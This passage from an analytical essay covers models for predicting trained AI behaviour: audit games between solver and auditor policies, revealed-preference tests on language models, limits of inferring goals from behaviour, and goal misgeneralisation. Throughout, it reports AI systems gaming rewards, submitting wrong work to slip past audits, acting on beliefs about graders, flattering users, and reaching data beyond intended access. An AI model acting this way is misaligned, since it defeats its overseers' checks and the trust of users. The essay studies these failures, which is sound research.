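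The number of responses just below the threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution would predict, with an interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference between the two could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.2% to 7.6%.

The policy did not avoid audits on a large scale. The share of responses that triggered an audit rose to 8.2% during training because the two proxies disagreed more. The policy never saw the gap between their scores, so it could only learn which kinds of response tended to attract fines. A model in which the agent knows the threshold and positions itself exactly relative to it would have predicted far more bunching than occurred.

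Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but they covered more responses than planned. Their win rate was 0.023 higher than that of random audits at 5%, with an interval that includes zero, and the improvement per audit was about the same for both.

### When the auditor responds too

So far, the audit rate has been a number somebody chose. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the auditor a second trained policy with its own rewards, so it may stop checking if checking doesn't increase its reward.

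Suppose an auditor checks a solver with probability q, and misconduct brings the solver a gain of Ω. If an audit finds misconduct, the solver receives D less reward than if it had complied, where D is the penalty gap. Misconduct therefore benefits the solver on average when Ω > q · D, which is Becker's condition again.

The auditor earns c for catching misconduct, pays k for every audit, and pays a further f if the solver turns out to have complied. Its average gain from an audit is

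(1 − a) · c − a · f − k.

With c at 1, k at 0.2 and f at 0.3, auditing leaves the auditor better off if the solver misbehaves often and worse off if it nearly always complies. If the penalty gap is also larger than the gain from misconduct, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the solver always complies, the auditor stops checking. The solver then misbehaves, the auditor starts checking again, and the solver goes back to complying.

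The only equilibrium is a mixed one, where each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Setting the auditor's gain to zero gives the solver's compliance, and setting Ω equal to q · D gives the audit rate:

a* = (c − k) / (c + f),  q* = Ω / D.

Compliance is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. If misconduct gains 0.3 and the penalty gap is 1, the audit rate is 0.30. Doubling the penalty gap to 2 halves the audit rate to 0.15 and leaves compliance at 0.62. Harsher penalties lower the audit rate but don't improve behaviour, a result known as the paradox of penalties. To raise compliance, the developers have to change the auditor's rewards. Doubling the reward for a catch, for example, raises compliance to 1.8/2.3, or about 0.78.

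The forecast changes if the developers can commit to an audit rate. With audits fixed at 30%, doubling the penalty gap raises the average loss from misconduct to 0.6, against a gain of 0.3, so a calculating solver always complies. Real people seem to fall between the two forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to the punishments more than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

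An auditor's interest in information can partly replace a commitment. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies an auditor that uses past detections to decide where to check. If it considers only the immediate benefit of a check, it stops checking where offences seem unlikely, collects no new data there, and does no better in the long run than an auditor that ignores the data. An auditor that also values what it might learn checks more often than the immediate benefit justifies, and the agents offend less. This advantage disappears if the agents can see the same data.

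Results also differ if the limit is on the number of punishments instead of the auditor's willingness to check. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue that raising the probability of punishment can tip a group from a high rate of violation to a low one, and so reduce the amount of punishment inflicted. Suppose 100 agents can each gain 0.3 from a violation, the penalty is 1, and the authorities can punish 10 of them. If everyone violates, each faces a 10% chance of punishment, so the expected penalty of 0.1 is less than the gain. If the authorities could punish 31, the expected penalty would be 0.31, which is more than the gain, and they might end up punishing nobody.

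### Why learning may not settle at the equilibrium

An indifferent solver that calculates its payoffs has no reason to comply exactly 62% of the time, and training does not hold a learning solver at that rate. Suppose compliance starts at 62% but the audit rate is 40% instead of 30%. Misconduct now loses on average, so training makes the solver comply more. Once compliance exceeds 62%, audits lose on average, so the auditor learns to check less. Compliance keeps rising until the audit rate drops below 30%, then starts to fall. By the time auditing is worthwhile again, the audit rate is well below its equilibrium value.

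If both probabilities followed the replicator equation, they would circle the equilibrium forever. With updates of finite size, they tend to spiral away from it. If they circle, their averages over a full circuit are still 0.30 and 0.62, because the pushes on each probability cancel out by the time it returns to its starting value. The paradox of penalties could then hold for the averages but fail at almost every moment. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary step might get a solver that nearly always complies or one that rarely does.

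Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rewards should change during training. They want a solver that complies and an auditor that rarely needs to check, but no fixed rewards make this an equilibrium as long as misconduct brings some gain. Because policies change gradually, however, continually adjusting the rewards might keep the policies near that outcome.

### A solver and an auditor that write code

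To try this, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a Python program for a task or abstained. The auditor wrote a single test that a correct program should pass and this one should fail, or abstained. Known tests showed whether the program really worked. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight reward profiles, favouring those that had recently led to good outcomes on a separate scale:

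| Outcome | Value to the developers |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1.0 |

On held-out tasks, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's responses to 28.6%. Their share hardly changed in the three baselines, ending at 60.8% with a fixed reward for right or wrong answers, 59.8% with the default profile throughout, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone. Each figure comes from a single training run.

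On 400 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the solver also wrote fewer wrong programs than the baseline trained with the fixed right-or-wrong reward (56.75% against 84%). But it solved fewer problems and scored worse on the developers' own scale, because it abstained so often. Its abstentions were mostly sensible. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every problem, it failed 99% of those it would have skipped, compared with 85% of all problems.

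The experiment is weaker evidence for changing the rewards than it appears from these numbers, because none of the baselines gave the solver much reason to abstain. Two of them gave a reward of 0 for both abstaining and submitting a wrong program, so a guess could only help. The default profile gave 0.1 for abstaining and 0.1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed, so only the risk of being flagged could favour abstaining. By round 46 the auditor flagged nothing 99.7% of the time. An optimality model would predict continued guessing in all three cases from the rewards and the lack of effective audits.

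Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor abstained because correct programs had become common and checking them was no longer worthwhile. This explanation doesn't fit the held-out tasks very well, since about 60% of responses there were still wrong at the end. The default profile also deducted 2 points for an invalid test, twice the reward for catching a wrong program. An auditor that often wrote invalid tests could therefore have scored higher by abstaining, even when most programs were wrong.

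The controller used all eight profiles about equally, between 8 and 11 times each, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Averaged over the run, the profiles gave the solver a reward of about 0.17 for abstaining and 0.02 for a wrong program that escaped the auditor. A fixed reward with those averages would also have discouraged hopeless guesses. Comparing it with the controller would show how much the adaptation contributed, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report a run with a fixed reward.

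A solver that trained alone received a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. An optimality model predicts that it will attempt any task it has more than a 10% chance of solving, but it abstained in 97.5% of its responses on the held-out tasks and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. Its average reward on the held-out tasks was about 0.11. The solver from the main experiment got 42% of these tasks right when forced to answer them all, so a similar model that always tried could have averaged about 0.42.

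The training algorithm is a likely cause. In its usual form, it compares eight responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If seven programs fail and one response abstains for 0.1, the abstention is reinforced exactly as strongly as a correct program worth 1 would be among seven failures. This makes the algorithm too insensitive to the size of a reward. On hard tasks, abstaining is reinforced as strongly as success is on easier ones, so it can become more common. Wang and colleagues' algorithm didn't divide by the spread, which made it too sensitive to the size of a reward, and a few huge fines dominated its updates. Neither algorithm reliably led to the behaviour with the best average payoff.

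Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a way to keep an auditor from gaining by staying silent. A trusted judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, and the auditor would lose reward for any mistake it let through. Suppose the judge reviews 10% of unflagged answers and never errs. Even if the auditor flags nothing, a penalty gap above 3 deters misconduct worth 0.3. If the judge rejects 80% of the bad answers it sees but also 20% of the good ones, the gap must exceed 5, because a solver that complies now risks the penalty too.

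### Oversight the policy can respond to

Becker's offender knows, or at least has a belief about, the chance of getting caught. A trained policy can respond to an audit only if it was trained under that audit or can detect the audit when it acts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call a behaviour "incentivized" only when the training signal makes it more probable.

This limits what the equations predict after training ends. Suppose developers deploy a solver that complies 62% of the time and then double the audit rate without telling it. If nothing it observes reveals the change, the extra audits may catch more mistakes but won't make it comply more often. Removing the audits wouldn't lower its compliance either, until the developers retrained it.

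A policy that can read about audits may respond to them without having experienced one. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol responded almost exactly to payoffs that it knew only from its prompt, and the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about the grader. For models like these, announcing audits might deter misconduct even if none took place, and a false belief that nobody is checking might encourage it.

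Developers could test which kind of policy they have by varying the audit rate and penalty stated in its prompt. A policy that multiplies the audit rate by the penalty should treat a 2% chance of losing 50 points like a 20% chance of losing 5, and should misbehave more if either chance is halved. A policy that behaves the same whatever the prompt states about audits is relying on what it learned in training, so announcing a heavier penalty won't change its behaviour.

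## Inferring an objective from choices and predicting in new conditions

Varying the audit rate stated in a prompt is one way to learn what a policy responds to without knowing its training. Economists developed a more general method for studying consumers. They observe what someone buys at different prices, look for a utility function that fits the purchases, and use it to predict purchases at new prices. Researchers now apply this method to language models.

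### Choices that some utility function could explain

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the method of inferring preferences from choices to Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1938. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the chosen bundle at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, they strictly prefer the one they chose, since they could have bought the other and spent the remaining money on more goods.

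Suppose an agent buys two goods. At prices of 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4), for a total of 10. The bundle (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so the agent strictly prefers (2, 4). At prices of 2 and 1, it buys (4, 2) for 10 when (2, 4) would have cost only 8, so it strictly prefers (4, 2). These preferences contradict each other, so no utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit both purchases.

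The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that arise across a chain of purchases. If an agent reveals that it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must not reveal that it strictly prefers C to A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them.

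Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which scores how far an agent falls short. It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget in the comparisons without leaving a contradiction. An agent with no contradictions scores 1. In the example, each rejected bundle costs 80% of what the agent spent, so the score is 0.8. The agent could have reached the same utility while spending 20% less.

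An agent can score 1 without calculating anything. If it always spends half its budget on each of the two goods, it buys the quantities that maximise their product, so it passes at any prices. The test checks only whether the agent's choices, on the budgets that the experimenter tried, are those it would make if it were maximising something.

A consistent set of choices usually fits many utility functions, which can predict different choices at new prices. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 buys (5, 5) when both prices are 1. The price of the second good then rises to 4 and the budget rises to 25. An agent that splits its spending evenly will now buy (12.5, 3.125), whereas one that wants equal amounts of both goods will buy (5, 5) again. Both would have made the first purchase. But any agent that satisfies GARP will buy at most 5 units of the second good. If it bought more, it would be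 choosing a bundle that was cheaper than (5, 5) at the old prices, even though it could still afford (5, 5).

### Consistency tests on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo this kind of test. The model divided 100 points between two goods in 25 tasks with different prices. In separate versions, the goods were risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to someone else, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to people.

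GPT was more consistent than the people in all four versions. The test was also demanding enough to be informative, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP. But the result depended heavily on presentation. The original instructions stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen, Liu and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, or offered a list of 11 bundles from the same budget, GPT's average scores fell:

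| Choice between | People, original wording | GPT, original wording | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Payments now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Payments to self and other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT reliably bought less of whatever became more expensive. With the reworded prices, this response almost disappeared for risky assets, and in the task about payments to itself and someone else, GPT tended to buy more of the more expensive good. The changes also made people less consistent, but to a smaller extent. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that when the format is unfamiliar, GPT may fall back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". They didn't test this explanation, but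 it fits what McCoy and colleagues found about common and rare text.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that four language models all scored significantly higher than simulated random agents. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which giving a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made it considerably less consistent, but telling GPT that it was elderly, female or college-educated had made no difference in the 2023 experiment. *Revealed Rationality* points out that the 2023 test used only two goods and few budgets. With two goods, an agent that avoids direct contradictions between pairs of purchases can't contradict itself through a longer chain, so tests with more goods would be harder to pass.

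*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and the model answered with a single letter. The probability of each letter shows how strongly the model prefers that option. Every model got a perfect score for preferring investments with a higher expected return and lower risk. The models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and scored between 0.857 and 1 on this test.

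The models did much worse when irrelevant details changed. A model should be equally likely to choose option A or B when both are the same investment, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two identically. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed the relative odds of choosing the original two, although it was irrelevant to the choice between them.

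Buchanan and Foster are right that the bias towards a letter has no economic consequence when the options are identical, but it can also decide between options that are close in value. They removed the bias from most of their measurements by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging. A deployed model is given the options in only one order, so a forecaster may need to know that order to predict a close choice.

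### How well estimated utilities predict

To estimate how the models trade return against risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β · (μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. These estimates imply different choices. Suppose one investment has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The second is better if β is below about 0.0076, so the formula predicts that Qwen will choose it and Ministral won't.

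Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow this formula with a chosen β, then estimated β from choices the model had not seen in training. The estimates were close to the targets, at 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Buchanan and Foster claim that both targets lie within the 95% interval, but the standard errors they report imply that neither does. The experiment shows that a fitted utility can predict choices between new sets of investments when developers have trained that utility into the model. It is weaker evidence about models trained with some other aim.

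*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven ordinary models' choices between pairs of outcomes, in areas such as policy and animals, and used them to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model in every area. Guessing would be right half the time, so the utilities captured something stable. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had found that such utilities extend to uncertain outcomes, especially in more capable models. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

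These are predictions about more questions of the same form. Economic games are a harder test because the model has to act, and its payoff depends on what someone else does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated a utility function for GPT-4o from three games, each with six sets of payoffs. In one game, the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees this choice before deciding whether to cooperate or defect. The utility function starts with the player's own payoff, subtracts an envy term for getting less than the other player and a guilt term for getting more, and gives some weight to what would happen if both players followed the same strategy.

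GPT-4o's estimated guilt was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Suppose the first player has cooperated. If the second player also cooperates, both get 45 points, but if it defects, it gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. Guilt reduces the value of defecting by 0.61 times this 80-point gap, from 90 to 41.2. That is less than 45, so GPT-4o should cooperate. For a person with a guilt of 0.24, defecting is still worth 70.8. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time in this situation, and people 15%.

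The same calculation favours cooperation for GPT-4o under all six sets of payoffs, so we can't tell from these data whether it weighs the payoffs. A forecaster who predicted that GPT-4o would always answer cooperation with cooperation would have been right 98% of the time. The utility function can do better than this forecast only in cases where it predicts something else. For example, it would predict defection if mutual cooperation earned only 30 points and the other payoffs stayed the same. Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, and they offer the estimates as a summary of its behaviour, not a description of its real preferences.

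The estimates don't carry over to other models either, even those from the same developer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in a bargaining game. The estimates can also change between versions of the same study. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu estimated GPT-4o's envy at 0.18 in the 2025 version, close to the human figure of 0.16, but at 0.035 in the 2026 version.

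Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that regulators use such estimates to predict how a model will behave under new payoffs, and they rightly insist on testing the predictions on new cases. Their example is a market where two models repeatedly set prices. Lu and colleagues had trained one version of GPT-4o to care only about its own payoff. It charged the competitive price when the prompt emphasised competition and a higher price when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion. Either price can be in a selfish firm's interest, depending on how it expects its rival to respond, so knowing that a model is selfish isn't enough to predict its prices.

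Predictions can also fail when researchers estimate a utility function from a model's answers to questions and apply it to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested earned more in every game than predicted from their answers. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where players can contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The two models' answers implied a fairly balanced division, but in the game they earned a lot while their partners earned little. A utility function fitted to their choices in the games gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff.

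Wording also affects the choices models make in games. Investment Executive, a Canadian financial publication, reports on a Federal Reserve staff paper in which most models offered close to an even split when dividing money with another party, but became more self-interested when the researchers described the same decision as a currency exchange. An estimated utility function is therefore most useful for predicting choices that look like the ones used to estimate it. We have much less reason to trust it when the format changes, even if the payoffs stay the same.

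### What behaviour cannot determine

Better data would fix only some of these problems. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind ask what we could predict if an agent maximised a known utility and we had unlimited observations of it. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect. We can see its choices and their results, but not the model.

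They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning its internal model gives the correct probability of every observable result of each decision in the training environment. The agent then enters an environment where something has changed. It is weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one decision because every internal model that fits the observations implies that some other decision is better. It is strongly predictable if we can rule out all decisions but one.

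Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the outcome Y lies between 0 and 1. For people who would have had Z = z anyway, the change makes no difference, so we know how each decision works for them. For everyone else, we have never seen what happens when Z = z. In the worst case, decision d gives all of these people an outcome of 0, and in the best case, an alternative d* gives them all an outcome of 1. We can rule out d* only if d is better even then:

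E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] · P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here P_d(z) is the share of people with Z = z under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is their average outcome. The agent may also observe some context, such as a patient's age. Under decision d, let q be the share of people who have both this context and Z = z, let m be their average outcome, and let n be the share of all people who don't have Z = z. Let Q, M and N be the same quantities under d*. The condition becomes

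m · q / (q + n) > (M · Q + N) / (Q + N).

This is the condition in the paper's first theorem. If no pair of decisions satisfies it, there are always two internal models that fit everything we have observed but imply different best decisions.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. Types 1 and 4 naturally have Z = 1, which stands for a certain blood pressure, and the others have Z = 0. The hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows whether each type recovers (1) or not (0), first in training and then with the drug, according to two possible internal models:

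| Type | Natural Z | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Drug, model A, treatment 0 | Drug, model A, treatment 1 | Drug, model B, treatment 0 | Drug, model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share recovering | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

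Both models fit every observation from training, where treatment 1 is better, and they agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. They differ on the other types, so an agent with model A will choose treatment 1 for patients who take the drug, while an agent with model B will choose treatment 0. Observing an agent for longer in training would not tell us which model it had.

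We can check this against the theorem. In training, 40% of patients have Z = 1 and recover with treatment 1, so treatment 1's worst case with the drug is 0.4. Only 20% have Z = 1 and recover with treatment 0, but treatment 0's best case adds the 60% of patients we know nothing about, which brings it to 0.8. Treatment 1's worst case is 0.4 below treatment 0's best case, so we can't rule out treatment 0. Treatment 0's worst case is 0.8 below treatment 1's best case, so we can't rule out treatment 1 either.

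We could predict more if training and use overlapped more. If recovery rates among patients who naturally have Z = 1 stayed the same, but these patients made up more than two-thirds of the total, we could rule out treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments can also narrow the range, and would settle the question if one of them already included patients on the drug. Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that something about Z has changed, and not how, we can never rule out any decision.

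Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the agent's beliefs may differ slightly from the observed probabilities, treatment 1's worst-case shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.55 in their calculation. If the agent has instead learned its own proxy for recovery, and that proxy indicates recovery for at least 90% of patients who recover, the shortfall is 0.64. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the shortfall is 1, so observing the agent doesn't help us predict its choice.

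These are worst-case results, so they don't mean that models A and B are equally likely. Someone who knows what kinds of model the training tends to produce might reasonably think one treatment much more likely than the other. But this knowledge has to come from something other than the agent's choices in training, much as the counting arguments about schemers depended on a prior over networks.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

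A well-known example of the hidden proxy problem comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In work published in 2021 and 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for something other than getting the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

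On the training levels, the goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same actions. The agent's choices on these levels would pass a consistency test, and a utility function based on either goal would predict them perfectly. Moving the coin rules out the first goal but doesn't confirm the second, because the agent might only have a habit of moving right. To distinguish that habit from the goal of reaching the end, the experimenters would need levels where the end is on the left.

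Language models give more recent examples. The prompts from Malenfant's first automatic method mostly failed once the unsafe option no longer had the highest value. The mistaken rule was in the prompt instead of the model's parameters, but it arose in the same way. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about the grader, which, much like moving the coin, revealed a preference that ordinary tasks could have hidden.

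A forecaster can therefore learn more from a few unusual cases than from many ordinary ones. The most useful cases are those where the plausible goals would lead to different actions, so someone has to think of the alternative goals before designing the test.

### An agent with the right goal and a mistaken model

Even an agent with the right goal can behave badly if it misunderstands the effects of its actions. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of grounding. The agent can consider only a limited set of models of the world, none of them correct. It acts, observes the results, adopts whichever model fits them best, and then chooses the best action according to that model. The behaviour is stable if the results of that action continue to fit the same model best.

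Suppose an assistant wants users' approval and can either agree with their mistakes or correct them. Users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections, but in every model the assistant can consider, corrections get 20 percentage points less approval than agreement. If the assistant always agrees, it observes 60% approval and concludes that corrections would get 40%. It has no reason to change, and nothing it observes contradicts its model. If it starts by always correcting, it observes 80% approval, concludes that agreement would get 100%, and switches to agreeing.

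A forecaster who knew only the objective and the true approval rates would predict that the assistant makes corrections. Raising the approval rate for corrections to 90% wouldn't help, because the assistant would still believe that agreement earned more approval. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers need to shape what an agent can believe, and that changing its rewards may not be enough.

The agent's behaviour may never settle. Suppose both kinds of answer get 60% approval, but in all the assistant's models the two rates add up to 140%. Whichever answer it gives, it will conclude that the other gets 80%, so it will keep switching. Xu and colleagues apply a theorem by the economists Esponda and Pouzo, which shows that the long-run actions of such an agent must belong to the set of Berk-Nash rationalizable actions. This set can include both stable habits and cycles like this one. We can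 find it by starting with all possible actions and repeatedly removing those that no belief could justify, given data from the actions that remain.

They report that experiments on six families of language models matched the theory's predictions about when behaviour is safe, stably unsafe or unstable. The theory helps explain how bad behaviour could survive good incentives, but it assumes an agent that keeps learning and acts on its current beliefs. The reinforcement learning methods described earlier directly reinforce whatever scores well, so if the assistant occasionally corrected a user and got more approval, training could make corrections more common regardless of what the assistant believed. The trap is more plausible for an agent that plans with a learned model or draws conclusions from feedback within a long conversation.

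A forecaster can also easily explain almost any behaviour after the fact by attributing the right mistaken beliefs to the agent. The forecaster should therefore measure the agent's beliefs separately, for example by asking it to predict the approval each answer would get, and then check whether its actions follow from those beliefs.

### Limiting the damage when the objective is unknown

When we can't predict what an agent will do, we may still be able to rule out some actions, as weak predictability requires. This is enough for safety if the actions we rule out include every dangerous one. Otherwise, developers can limit the harm the remaining actions could do. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study this approach in *Friend or Foe*, where an AI decides who gets a treatment and may be either aligned with its designer or working against them.

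Suppose that 40 of 100 patients would benefit from a treatment and the other 60 would be harmed. To the designer, each benefit is worth 1 and each harm is worth −1. Without further information, the best plan is to treat nobody, which has a value of 0. The designer could instead let the AI choose exactly 25 patients to treat. If the AI can identify who would benefit, an aligned AI will achieve 25, but a misaligned one will choose 25 patients who would be harmed, for a value of −25.

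The designer can also restrict what the AI learns about the patients. Suppose the AI can learn that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never learn enough to put a patient's chance of benefiting below 20%. An aligned AI might still find 25 patients who are certain to benefit, so the best case remains 25. The worst a misaligned AI can do is choose 25 patients who each have a 20% chance of benefiting. On average, 5 of them benefit and 20 are harmed, for a value of −15. The restriction improves the worst case by 10 and leaves the best case unchanged.

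Fudenberg and Liang show that restrictions on the certainty of an AI's predictions should generally be lopsided. If a treatment is unlikely to help a group, the designer should let predictions about who would benefit be as certain as possible, but may want to limit the certainty of predictions about who would be harmed. If the treatment is likely to help, the reverse is true. A cautious designer should rely on the AI only for groups where the treatment helps about half the time. A designer who worries less about the worst case can also rely on it for groups where the result is more certain.

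Whether to use the AI still depends on the designer's attitude to risk. A designer who judges a plan by a weighted average of its best and worst cases should use the AI with restricted information if the weight on the worst case is below 62.5%. Without the restriction, the limit would be 50%.

The range from −15 to 25 holds for any way of choosing the 25 patients, so the designer doesn't need to know the AI's objective, or even whether it has one. But the designer does need to enforce the number of treatments and know how much the AI's information can reveal. This is realistic for a system that can only select names from a list, but much less so for an agent like the K2 Team's, which recovered a destroyed log by finding a copy that nobody had meant it to reach.

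## When the maximising assumption fails and how to tell

A trained policy may do something an optimality model didn't predict because the modeller misdescribed the objective, a constraint or the list of actions. The policy may then still be close to optimal for the problem it really faced. Or the description may be accurate and the policy may do worse than it could. A forecaster can fix a wrong description by studying the training setup more closely. If the policy isn't near any relevant optimum, a better description won't help, and the forecaster needs a different kind of model.

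We can often tell these cases apart by using the training score to compare what the policy did with what our model predicted. If the policy's behaviour scores higher, we overlooked something when we built the model. If it scores lower, the policy failed to maximise that score, or learned the behaviour in a stage of training that used a different score.

### Policies that beat their modellers

In many of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, the surprising behaviour scored higher than the expected one. In one experiment, the designers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game because they assumed a high score meant racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It didn't need to finish the race, and it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

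Suppose that racing earns 1,000 points in 100 seconds, while circling earns 120 points every 10 seconds, or 1,200 points in 100 seconds. A modeller who assumed that the agent would try to win was wrong about the objective. Correcting the objective is a legitimate repair because the corrected model makes a new prediction. If the targets took more than 12 seconds to reappear, circling would earn less than racing, so an agent trained in that version of the game should race.

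Modellers also get constraints wrong. Researchers who wanted a simulated humanoid to find many different gaits removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell over. They assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground almost all the time, but the humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips.

The list of actions can be incomplete even when the reward is sound. Agents that controlled units in StarCraft II learned to move them outside the area where the agents had control. The game's built-in program then took over the units and fought well enough to raise the agents' reward. Experts also leave out good actions. When the Go program AlphaGo made its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant.

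A list of possible strategies that was good enough for predicting one policy may be too short for a better one. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle. 40% of the time, the agent triggered the reward without finding the Oracle, by eating a monster that made it hallucinate so that other monsters sometimes looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs found it because it explored more deeply.

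The forecaster also needs to know which environment the policy was optimised for. One controller learned to play Doom entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game. It found movements that stopped the monsters from firing in the imitation but would be useless in the real game. The controller was good at the problem it was trained on, so someone who scored it only in the real game would wrongly conclude that training had failed to optimise it.

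We can't estimate from the anecdotes how often forecasts fail in this way, because people remember and submit surprising cases. An agent that raced as expected wouldn't have been included in the collection.

Exploiting a loophole doesn't prove that a policy is near the optimum, either. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to make tools in Minecraft, and it learned to trigger the reward for an item without really making it. The fake item couldn't be used to make anything else, so the agent missed the larger rewards for better tools and earned less than it could have by making real ones. Another agent, which started from a model trained only on the opening minutes of human play, avoided this loophole.

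### Three ways to fall short

To measure the three errors that Maier and colleagues blame for trained models missing their objective, let L be the average loss in the conditions of use, where lower is better, and consider four functions:

- f* is the best of all possible functions.
- g is the best function that the network can represent.
- h is the function that does best on the training data, among those the network can represent.
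- f is the function that training actually produces.

The shortfall is then

L(f) − L(f*) = [L(f) − L(h)] + [L(h) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L(f*)].

From left to right, the brackets contain the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, and a small model has to state it but can answer only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Its loss is the squared distance from the truth. Its best answer is 50%, and the loss of 0.01 is the approximation error. In the training data it rained on 8 days out of 10, so 75% fits the data best. That answer has a loss of 0.0225, which is 0.0125 more than the loss at 50%, and this difference is the estimation error. Training starts at 0 and moves up one step at a time, but stops at 25%. The loss there is 0.1225, which is 0.10 more than the loss at 75%, and this difference is the optimisation error.

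Optimisation error can be negative and offset another error, so Maier and colleagues are not quite right that none of these errors can be negative and that any one of them is enough to make a model miss its objective. If training stops one step later, at 50%, the loss is 0.01 and the optimisation error is −0.0125, which exactly cancels the estimation error. Developers often stop training early because a model that fits its training data less closely may do better on new data.

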